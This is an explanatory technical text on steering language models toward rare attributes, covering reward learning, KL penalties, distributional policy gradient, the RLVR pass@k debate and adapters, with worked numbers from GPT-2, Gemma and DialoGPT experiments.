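The slope p(1 − p) is an average over many samples. In the simplest form of reward learning, each successful sample contributes 1 − p and each failure contributes nothing. At p = 0.001, about 999 samples in 1,000 leave the weights unchanged. A developer can't fix this just by making steps a thousand times larger, because the rare success would then cause a huge, unreliable change.

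Many current methods sample a group of N outputs for each prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. If every output fails, every reward equals the average and the prompt provides no training signal. If each output succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^N, which is also the failure rate of best-of-N. For N = 8, that is about 6% when p is 0.3 and 99.2% when p is 0.001.

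Several papers from 2026 try to give reward learning the strength of the supervised signal. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the expansion

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The log of the success rate p can be expanded as a sum whose k-th term contains the chance that k samples all fail. Ordinary reward learning raises only the first term, p − 1, but the later terms matter most when p is small. Raising the whole sum multiplies the gradient of p by 1/p, which gives more weight to prompts on which success is rare, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. For two prompts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.001, the slopes with respect to the logit of p are about 0.25 and 0.001 under expected reward, but 0.5 and 0.999 under log p.

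To estimate this gradient, a program averages over the successful samples in a group instead of over all N. With one success among eight samples, that success counts eight times as much as it would in an ordinary average, as *ANCORA* (2026) points out. But the estimate is still zero when no sample succeeds, and *RL2ML* (2026) notes that it matches the expansion only up to the N-th term. Adding up those terms gives an average weight of

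(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

This weight cannot exceed N. At p = 0.001 and N = 8 it is about 8, far below the 1,000 required for log p. Reaching 950 would take about 3,000 samples per prompt. The new formula makes better use of rare successes without making them more frequent.

### Where the examples come from

Supervised learning gets its strong signal only if people or another model supply examples, but the base model then never has to produce a success by luck. The signal is strongest where an example departs most from what the model would have written. In the invented example from the beam search section, the base model gives "How" a probability of 0.12 as the first word, and gives "very" and "dull" 0.95 each when they follow. Training on the written reply "How very dull" pushes up the logit of "How" with a strength of 0.88, and the logits of the other two words with a strength of only 0.05 each.

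Outside examples also bring their own style and subject matter. Khalifa and colleagues tested CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model that writes positive or negative text according to a code at the start. CTRL learned its sentiment codes from product reviews. Asked to continue "The chicken" negatively, it wrote "The chicken died on me after 8 months" and added that the unit was not suitable for young chickens. The text is negative, but the base model's own negative continuations would rarely look like this.

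Samples from the base model avoid that problem. A developer can draw many texts, keep those that pass the test and fine-tune on them. The texts that pass follow the conditioned distribution g exactly, so they keep the base model's style. But the number that pass depends on the base rate. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter OpenAI model, which took about 48 hours. About 4,600 contained "amazing". For a word with a base rate of 0.00006, a million texts would yield about 60 examples.

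Khalifa and colleagues set aside 500 of the 4,600 texts to check for memorisation and trained on the rest. When the model predicted the unseen texts best, about 56% of its samples contained "amazing". Further training raised that share but worsened its predictions of the unseen texts, which means it was beginning to memorise its examples. They took this as a hint that strict requirements are hard to impose without moving far from the base model. It is only a hint, since they tried one word, one small model and about 4,100 training texts.

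Kim and colleagues ran into the same shortage with Gemma-2B. At a base rate of 0.0023, a budget of 800,000 samples yields only about 1,840 examples. Training on filtered samples helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. They attribute the plateau partly to the shortage and partly to continuing to sample from the original model as the trained model moved away from it.

Prompting can produce many more texts with the desired attribute. When Kim and colleagues instructed Gemma-2B to include "amazing", it used the word much more often, without any training. But the prompted texts were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.488 compared with 0.365 for texts from g, and the word tended to appear near the beginning. Fine-tuning on these texts alone would teach the model that pattern as well as the word.

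### The target of reward training with a KL penalty

Average reward is a poor training target on its own, because a model can maximise it by writing the same top-rated sentence every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it can happen even with an accurate reward and enough exploration, because the collapsed model is the best one by this measure.

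Reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore subtracts the KL penalty introduced in the first section. With π for the trained model's distribution, the objective is

J(π) = average of r(y) over samples from π − β · KL(π ‖ a)

To see why the tilted distribution q maximises this objective, start from q(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of q:

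r(y) = β · log( q(y)/a(y) ) + β · log Z

Putting this into J makes the terms with log a(y) cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals q and negative otherwise, so q is the only maximizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act in several steps.

Training with a KL penalty therefore has the same target as ideal reweighting, and Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning and decoding as two ways of approximating it. A wrong reward makes the target wrong for both. Even with the right target, fine-tuning can fail to reach q because training stops too early or because no setting of the weights produces it.

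For a yes-or-no reward, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). Raising the probability of "amazing" from 0.23% to 95% requires multiplying its odds by about 8,200, which corresponds to a β of about 0.11. With the same β, an attribute with a base rate of 30% would reach more than 99.9%, but one with a base rate of 0.008% would reach only about 40%. If a developer uses one β for every prompt, the attribute stays least common on the prompts where it was rarest.

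The one-parameter model also shows how training approaches this target. If θ₀ is the starting value of θ, the slope of the penalised objective is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) · (1 − β(θ − θ₀))

The bracket reaches zero when the log odds have risen by 1/β, which is the optimum just described. The penalty changes where training ends, but the factor p(1 − p) remains, so the signal is still weak at a low base rate and training starts just as slowly as before.

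### Distributional policy gradient

With any finite β, the target still includes some texts without the attribute. Khalifa and colleagues instead trained directly towards g, in which every text has it. Their approach, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), trains with a version of distributional policy gradient, an algorithm from 2019.

The algorithm minimises KL(g ‖ π), which reverses the order of the distributions in the previous formula. KL(π ‖ g) would be infinite, because a softmax model always gives some probability to texts without the attribute, and g gives them none. KL(g ‖ π) is finite, and it is large when the trained model gives too little probability to texts that are common under g. Minimising it therefore discourages the model from repeating a few successful sentences.

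Minimising KL(g ‖ π) amounts to supervised learning on samples from g. Since these are hard to obtain, the program draws each text y from another distribution u, called the proposal, and gives it the weight

a(y) · b(y) / u(y)

where b(y) is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. At first the proposal is the base model, so every success has a weight of 1 and the method is the same as training on filtered samples. From time to time, the program estimates whether the trained model has come closer to g than the current proposal. If it has, the trained model becomes the new proposal, and successes arrive more often.

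The weights then correct for sampling from the trained model instead of the base model. Suppose training has made one successful sentence 400 times as likely as it was under the base model, and another only 40 times as likely. Their weights are 1/400 and 1/40, so each sample of the second sentence counts ten times as much as a sample of the first. Ordinary reward learning would weight both sentences equally and reinforce the more common one more often.

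Khalifa and colleagues compared training with and without updating the proposal, using the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which had base rates of very roughly one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Training was faster with the updates, and the difference was larger for rarer words.

The updates remain noisy while successes are scarce. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) reduced the noise by subtracting a baseline from each weight. When the trained model is also the proposal, the baseline is the base rate p. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and makes every update vanish once the model matches g, because every weight then equals p.

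One experiment tested the baseline by training GPT-2 small to produce texts containing the word "amazing". With the baseline and 256 texts per update, the share of texts containing the word reached 50% after a million samples. With 2,048 texts per update, it took four million. Without the baseline, training with 256 texts per update never reached 50%. If one in 1,000 texts contains the word at the start of training, about 77% of batches of 256 contain no texts with it.

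### The single-word experiments

Khalifa and colleagues ran the largest early comparison of these training methods on rare attributes. They trained GPT-2 small to include a particular word in 25-token texts, separately for each of nine words. The approximate base rates were 0.007 for "US", 0.004 for "China", 0.002 for "Canada", 0.001 for "amazing", 0.0006 for "restaurant", 0.0005 for "Paris", 0.00009 for "Vampire", 0.00008 for "Wikileaks" and 0.00006 for "amusing". Using the formula for the minimum in the first section, a model that always includes the word must have a KL divergence from the original model of at least 5.0 for "US" and 9.7 for "amusing".

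These rates are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Khalifa and colleagues report a rate of 0.0046 for "amazing" in the million texts they drew for their supervised test, while Korbak and colleagues give 0.0001 for the same word and model. Differences in text length and sampling settings may explain part of the disagreement.

The team added four tests with word lists and four with classifiers, then compared GDC with three kinds of reward learning. The table shows the combined results for all 17 tests.

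| Method | What training aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | The highest average reward, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure | Quickly reached high success, but moved very far from GPT-2 and repeated words |
| REINFORCE with a different reward | The highest average of a(y) · b(y) | Often wrote one fluent sentence over and over |
| Reward with a KL penalty | The tilted distribution | Slightly higher success than GDC, but less variety and much less stable training |
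| GDC | The conditioned distribution g | Success rose steadily but stayed below 100%, with the lowest divergence and the most variety |

A success rate alone would not have revealed the repetition in one of the classifier tests, where the target was very positive text. When the reward was a(y) · b(y), all 10,000 samples from the trained model were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. In 10,000 samples from the model trained with a KL penalty, that sentence appeared 4,418 times and another appeared 3,560 times.

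The penalised method also limited how often the rarest words could appear. It adjusted β during training to keep the divergence from GPT-2 near 6.0, and at that divergence a word as rare as "Wikileaks" can appear in at most about 70% of samples.

Another set of tests gives exact success rates for GDC. The base model was GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Every generated biography had to be about a given field, and half had to be about women, who made up 7.4% of the subjects before GDC training.

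| Field | Share in the field before | Share in the field after | Share about women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Ranked by share, the four fields are in the same order after training as before. Training changed science the most, multiplying its odds by about 240 compared with about 60 for sports, but science started so low that it still finished last. Four fields are too few to establish a rule, and the requirement about women may have affected each field differently.

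GDC could also overcome a lean towards positive text. Khalifa and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each of five short openings, such as "The potato". When the target was negative sentiment, 51% of GDC's continuations were negative, compared with 14% for PPLM, 16% for CTRL with the same sampling settings, and 44% for CTRL with the settings its developers recommended. For positive sentiment, GDC's lead over PPLM was small, at 56% versus 52%, and CTRL did best with its recommended settings, at 78%. GDC's text also had the lowest perplexity, but this was measured with another GPT-2 small, which probably gave lower perplexity to text from a fine-tuned copy of the same model.

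These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and a single required word is a simple attribute. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on six tests involving words, word lists and sentiment. They again found that plain reward learning succeeded quickly but made the output less varied, and that training with a KL penalty was unstable.

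Kim and colleagues later applied distributional policy gradient to the larger Gemma-2B and found that the slow start is largely avoidable. They used the prompted model as the first proposal, so training had many successes from the beginning, and the weights corrected much of the distortion from the prompt. Among texts containing "amazing", average similarity was 0.372 after training with distributional policy gradient, close to the 0.365 for g. On the stories with unhappy openings, their training raised the share of happy endings from 0.5% to 30.6%. Prompting helped less with these stories, which they attributed to the use of a smaller model, GPT-2.

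Even the improved method left most texts without the attribute. It raised the share of texts containing "amazing" from 0.23% to 41.6%, which multiplies the odds by about 310. Reaching 95% would require multiplying them by about 8,200.

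## Whether reinforcement learning gets beyond the base model

Reward training made "amazing" far more common in Gemma-2B's texts, but the model could already write the word. Correct solutions to hard maths problems are also rare, and it is less clear that the base model can produce them at all. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reward training lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they already solved occasionally.

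The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program checks each answer against an answer key, or runs the model's code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Most of the studies use GRPO, an algorithm that compares rewards within a group of answers.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives its expected value as the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all problems, where p is the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. The same formula gives the success rate of best-of-N with a perfect scorer when N = k.

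Pass@1 is the average base rate, so it mostly reflects problems that the model solves often. Problems with low base rates contribute more as k grows. A problem with a base rate of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum over problems at k = 1 and 0.92 at k = 256.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves with probability 0.3 and 0.01 per attempt, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.0001. Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. If the trained model has a lower pass@k than the base model for any k, its success rate must have fallen on at least one problem.

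A higher pass@256 is harder to interpret. Training could have raised a success rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, or raised one from practically zero. It is useful to ask how small the base model's success rate was and how far training raised it.

### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions. For maths, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, allowing up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem depending on the benchmark. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

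The same pattern held for programming and for maths problems with pictures. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a school maths contest, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems.

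| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The results at large k, where each model gets many attempts per problem, are more mixed than Yue and colleagues suggest when they write that base models consistently win. After 150 steps, the GRPO model solved more MATH500 problems in 256 attempts than the base model. Models trained with five other algorithms also beat the base model on this test, although the lead was never more than six problems out of 500. The trained models' clearest losses came with longer training, after which pass@256 on Omni-MATH, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, was 5.2 points below the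 base model's.

### Longer training

Other researchers argue that longer and more careful training can make new problems solvable. Their main example is ProRL, a 2025 method that uses a KL penalty and periodically resets the penalty's reference model. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's developers reported lasting gains on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

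In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested two ProRL models with many more attempts, up to 8,192 per maths question. Four members of the team had also worked on ProRL. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

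Some of these changes are due to chance, since a question with a success rate of 0.0001 has about a 56% chance of at least one success in 8,192 attempts. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The imbalance was smaller for larger models. A 14-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4 gained 16 questions and lost 23, which could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues also measured probabilities without sampling, by computing the perplexity of solutions that stronger models had written. On AIME 2024 questions that only the starting model solved, the perplexity of solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 1.70 to 2.12 after training. That rise makes a 100-token passage about 4 billion times less likely. On competition questions that only the trained model solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

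Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the first ProRL model's results on five kinds of puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection.

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest k | Starting model at that k | ProRL at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
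| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

The graph-colouring result is good evidence that reward training can raise a very low base rate. The starting model solved only 2.3% of these puzzles within eight attempts, so a single attempt probably succeeded less than 1% of the time. After training, a single attempt succeeded 88% of the time. The starting model could already solve 90% of the puzzles within 4,096 attempts, so the ability was not new, though someone who had tested only two attempts per puzzle might have thought that training created it.

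Part of the gain on such puzzles may come from formatting. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles, while the starting model often gave answers in a format the checking program rejected. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and repaired many answers before scoring them, but they still think formatting may explain some of the newly solved questions.

*INFUSER* (2026) reports that its trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base stayed ahead of the base model on four sets of maths problems at every number of attempts, k, up to 128. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the two models' curves crossed at k = 4. A limit of 128 attempts gives little information about base rates far below 1%.

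### Why rare successes can disappear

The ideal target of reward training would never lower pass@k. Wu and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor:

exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

This factor is always at least 1, so no success rate can fall. The losses must therefore come from differences between actual training and this target.

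One likely cause is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which prompts share solution strategies, and training makes some strategies more common and others less common. Suppose a model uses method A on 90% of attempts and method B on 10%, and cannot predict from the prompt which one will work. Method A solves 90 of 100 problems, and method B solves the other 10. Pass@1 is then 82%, and pass@100 is almost 100%.

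The average reward is 0.9 for method A and 0.1 for method B. With β = 0.1, tilting by these averages multiplies the odds of A over B by e⁸, or about 2,980, which leaves B with about 0.004% of attempts. Pass@1 rises to 90%, but pass@100 falls to about 90% because the model now almost never uses B, the only method that solves the last ten problems.

Small training groups can make reinforcement learning more likely to lose rare solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the model can solve with repeated sampling but rarely solves during training. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. These groups provide no signal to preserve the rare solution, while training on other prompts keeps changing the shared weights. The paper's remedy is to keep the model close to its original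 distribution on such prompts and to sharpen it only where successes are common enough.

Yue and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at large k, although the base model still eventually scored higher. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Keeping the model close to its starting point on average therefore doesn't necessarily preserve its rare successes.

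*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model already solves. Such training adds almost nothing to pass@k at large k and can reduce it. When the researchers limited updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. In a fixed set of problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, some became solvable during ordinary RLVR.

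Chance inflates such counts. If the base model solves a problem with probability 0.001 per attempt, it fails all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, and a second run of 256 attempts by the unchanged model would solve the problem about 23% of the time. A fair analysis has to subtract the problems that the base model would solve on a second run, or compare gains with losses, as Wu and colleagues did.

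The most recent theory paper, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026), is still pessimistic, arguing that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. This can hold only under certain conditions, because reweighting each prompt separately can raise pass@1 without lowering pass@k, and *INFUSER* found no such loss on maths up to 128 attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (September 2026) concludes that a crossover shows how training moved probability across prompts, not a fixed limit on what the base model can learn.

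### Lucky guesses, contamination and sampling settings

A model can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows whenever the success rate is above zero, which is a serious problem when few answers are possible. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of solving a given problem within 1,024 attempts and more than a 99.9% chance within 8,192. By itself, the ProRL starting model's pass@8192 of 93.3% on AIME 2024 is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

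The base model probably benefits more from lucky guesses, because its answers are more varied. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over many values. On AIME 2024, the entropy fell from 2.15 to 1.24 after ProRL training.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32 for this reason. But a model that solves a problem with probability 0.001 per attempt has only a 3% chance of solving it in 32 attempts, so results in this range can't settle a dispute about rare successes.

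Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of elementary maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, with easily guessed problems removed, the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four. They also found the crossing on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although the hand-checked samples are small.

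*Beyond Pass@k* notes that parts of popular maths benchmarks may have been in the models' original training data. A base model might then occasionally recall a memorised answer, which would look like solving the problem at a low rate. This contamination doesn't automatically favour the base or the trained model, since both share the same original data, but it may make rare successes seem more common than they would be on problems the model has never seen.

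Sampling settings can reduce a solution's probability to exactly zero. Both teams used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. Suppose the model gives one next word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The temperature changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025. Nucleus sampling then removes the second word, and with it every solution that depends on that word. If training raises the word's original probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the word survives the cut-off, and the model appears to have gained a new ability.

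### Composing skills

Reward training might also raise a very low success rate by making each step of a task more reliable. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, which is too rare to give much training signal. The model completes a task with only two such steps 25% of the time, so about 90% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. If training on the short task raised the reliability of each step to 0.9, and the improvement carried over to the ten-step task, the model would complete that task 35% of the time.

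The evidence is divided on whether such improvements carry over to other problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on a single maths skill often raised accuracy on that skill above 69%, but the gains did not reliably extend to problems that combined skills. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills helped little with tasks that combined them, while training on the combined tasks helped more with the separate skills.

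Training on short combinations has worked better. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after ordinary RLVR. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models learned to combine more numbers than in training and to build expressions with new structures, although some structures remained difficult.

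Researchers disagree about whether a model must have seen any combinations of skills before reward training starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the earlier supervised examples included some two-part problems. Without those examples, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model could learn to combine skills through reward training when the supervised examples had taught only the separate skills. The difference may come from how often the models completed combined tasks before reward training, since a model that almost never completes a combined task receives almost no reward for it.

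### Curricula that raise the base rate in steps

A curriculum orders the training problems so that the model succeeds often enough to learn at each stage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-round version on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each round begins with 256 attempts per problem, and the number of attempts before the first success determines the problem's difficulty level.

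A stronger teacher model then writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model being trained can solve. Ten of these needed more than 32 attempts, and the other ten were still unsolved after 256. The model trains on these solutions with supervised learning, then with GRPO on a wider set of problems of suitable difficulty. The next round measures difficulty again, so problems that were too hard before can become useful for reward training.

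The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had not solved, but failed on 38 that they had, so the number of unsolved problems fell by 188, to 350. The net reduction of 188 is a safer figure than 226, because a second run would solve some of the original 538 by chance alone.

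These results don't show what reward training can do alone, because the teacher's solutions could have supplied the missing methods. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems in one attempt, while Wu and colleagues measured 85% for the much smaller DeepSeek model that ProRL started from. The test may have rejected or cut off many correct solutions, so some of the improvement could come from shorter or better formatted answers.

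### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation is supervised learning on solutions from a stronger model, so the trained model doesn't have to find them itself. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the distilled model scored clearly higher at every k they tested. The comparison with RLVR is uneven, however, because distillation provides complete solutions rather than just feedback on whether each answer is correct.

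Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same maths problems in two ways. After supervised fine-tuning, the number of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose or stayed the same on all six benchmarks. After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, that number fell on four of them.

On Minerva, DAPO was the most accurate with a single attempt, solving 40.8% of problems compared with 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. A developer who plans to draw many candidates and can check them reliably would therefore do better on this benchmark with the supervised model, or even the base model, than with the reward-trained one.

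## Small trained additions to a frozen model: residual adaptation

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model, so a developer who wants six tones has to train and store six full copies. Freezing the base model and training a small addition for each tone takes less training and storage. Residual adapters and LoRA put the addition inside the model's layers. Other methods instead multiply the model's output probabilities by weights from a second, usually smaller network.

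### The residual adapter and LoRA

A transformer, the type of network behind DialoGPT and most other language models, processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents a token and its context. A residual adapter takes the hidden state after a layer and adds a correction to it. For a hidden state h of d numbers, Madotto and colleagues used

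Adapter(h) = h + ReLU( LN(h) · D ) · U

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a standard mean and spread. D is a d × m matrix that compresses the result to m numbers, where m is much smaller than d. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. U is an m × d matrix that expands the result back to d numbers, which the adapter adds to the original hidden state. If U is all zeros, the adapter changes nothing, so training can start from the base model's exact behaviour.

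Each layer needs 2 · d · m new parameters, plus a few for layer normalisation. DialoGPT's medium version has 24 layers and a hidden size of d = 1,024, so m = 100 gives about 4.9 million new parameters, or 1.4% of the model's 345 million. Madotto and colleagues report adding less than 1.5% per attribute. Six adapters of this size have about 30 million parameters in total, compared with about 2.1 billion for six copies of the model.

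LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a related method that Hu and colleagues published in 2021, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W inside a layer, giving W + B · A. If W is d × d, B is d × r and A is r × d, the addition has 2 · d · r parameters, as many as an adapter with m = r. LoRA has no ReLU between its two matrices, so a developer can add B · A to W once after training and run the model at its original speed. An adapter remains a separate step because its ReLU's effect depends on the input.

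### Every softmax model is a reweighted base model

Adapters and weighted decoding look very different, but both multiply the base model's next-token probabilities by positive weights. Write u for the prompt and the text so far, v for a possible next token, a for the base model and π for any other softmax model with the same vocabulary. Define

w(v, u) = π(v | u) / a(v | u)

A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so this ratio always exists and is positive. Multiplying both sides by a(v | u) gives

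π(v | u) = a(v | u) · w(v, u)

The products a(v | u) w(v, u) already add up to one because they are the probabilities of π. Any adapted or fully fine-tuned model is therefore the base model with its probabilities multiplied by a positive weight for each token and context. Conversely, multiplying a(v | u) by positive weights w(v, u) and renormalising gives a softmax whose logits are the base logits plus log w(v, u).

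A classifier learns to rate texts, and a developer then chooses a control strength to convert its ratings into weights. Supervised training of an adapter instead adjusts the weights directly until the example replies become likely in their contexts. After "I'm going to get a couple", a high control strength could force in a negative word. Training is unlikely to change the probability of "of" much there, because "of" is as common in negative replies as in cheerful ones.

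An adapter can give a rare word the weight of 9,999 from the earlier example by raising its logit by 9.2 relative to the others, and it can learn to raise it only where the word fits. Madotto and colleagues sampled from the ten most likely words, and an adapter, unlike re-ranking, could also move a word into that set.

However, an adapter can't set each token's weight independently, as a hand-written word list can, because DialoGPT's frozen output layer computes about 50,000 logits from 1,024 numbers. A small m restricts the adapter further. Like any softmax model, the adapted model also can't rule out unwanted tokens completely.

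### How PPLM changes the hidden states

Madotto and colleagues trained their adapters on example replies generated with PPLM, a method for steering a language model without training the model itself. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, which uses either a word list or a small classifier. The classifier has about 1,000 parameters per attribute and takes the model's hidden states as input.

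A transformer stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token and consults them when it predicts the next one. PPLM changes these stored numbers. Write H for them and ΔH for the change, which starts at zero. The program computes the gradient g of the log probability that the classifier gives to the attribute, then updates

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where α is the step size and γ controls how far the length of the gradient matters. It repeats this 3 to 10 times for each token before it computes the new next-token probabilities. Changing H can be thought of as giving the model a slightly different reading of the conversation so far.

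Without constraints, these updates find hidden states that satisfy the classifier but produce unrealistic text. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the KL divergence between the changed and unchanged next-token distributions. They also combine the two distributions by multiplying them, with the changed one raised to a power between 0.8 and 0.95 and the unchanged one raised to one minus that power. If the updates raise a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 without changing the relative odds of the other words, combining the distributions with a power of 0.9 lowers it to about 0.28. The base model's low probability for the word keeps its final probability lower, which protects fluency but makes rare attributes harder to reach.

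The classifier can also rank several finished samples. As a baseline, Dathathri and colleagues ranked samples from the unmodified model. They report that this worked moderately well in some cases and poorly in others, as one would expect if the model produced some attributes more often than others.

### The DialoGPT comparison

Madotto and colleagues compared plain DialoGPT, word-level weighted decoding, PPLM and adapters on six attributes: positive tone, negative tone, questions, business, sport, and science and technology. They cut 100 conversations into 1,100 short dialogue histories, using 80% to generate the adapters' training replies and the rest for testing. Every system, including plain DialoGPT, generated ten replies and returned the one the attribute classifier scored highest, so the test compares four ways of producing candidates.

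Separate classifiers, trained on other data, then judged the chosen replies. The results below appear in both the paper and *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text, and the last column is the number of different words divided by the length of the text.

| System | Positive | Negative | Business | Science and technology | Sport | Perplexity | Variety of words |
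|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DialoGPT | 65.7% | 19.4% | 17.4% | 91.0% | 27.9% | 39.6 | 0.22 |
| Weighted decoding | 58.2% | 28.9% | 19.4% | 91.0% | 36.8% | 53.0 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 75.1% | 51.7% | 47.3% | 93.0% | 59.2% | 45.9 | 0.24 |
| Adapter | 93.0% | 73.1% | 68.7% | 99.0% | 83.1% | 41.6 | 0.17 |

The first row shows how much re-ranking depends on what the base model already writes. Ten samples nearly always included a reply about science and technology, but usually didn't include a negative reply or one about sport. Madotto and colleagues suspect that DialoGPT leans towards technical topics because Reddit discussions do. When asked what it did for a living, it often answered that it was a computer science student.

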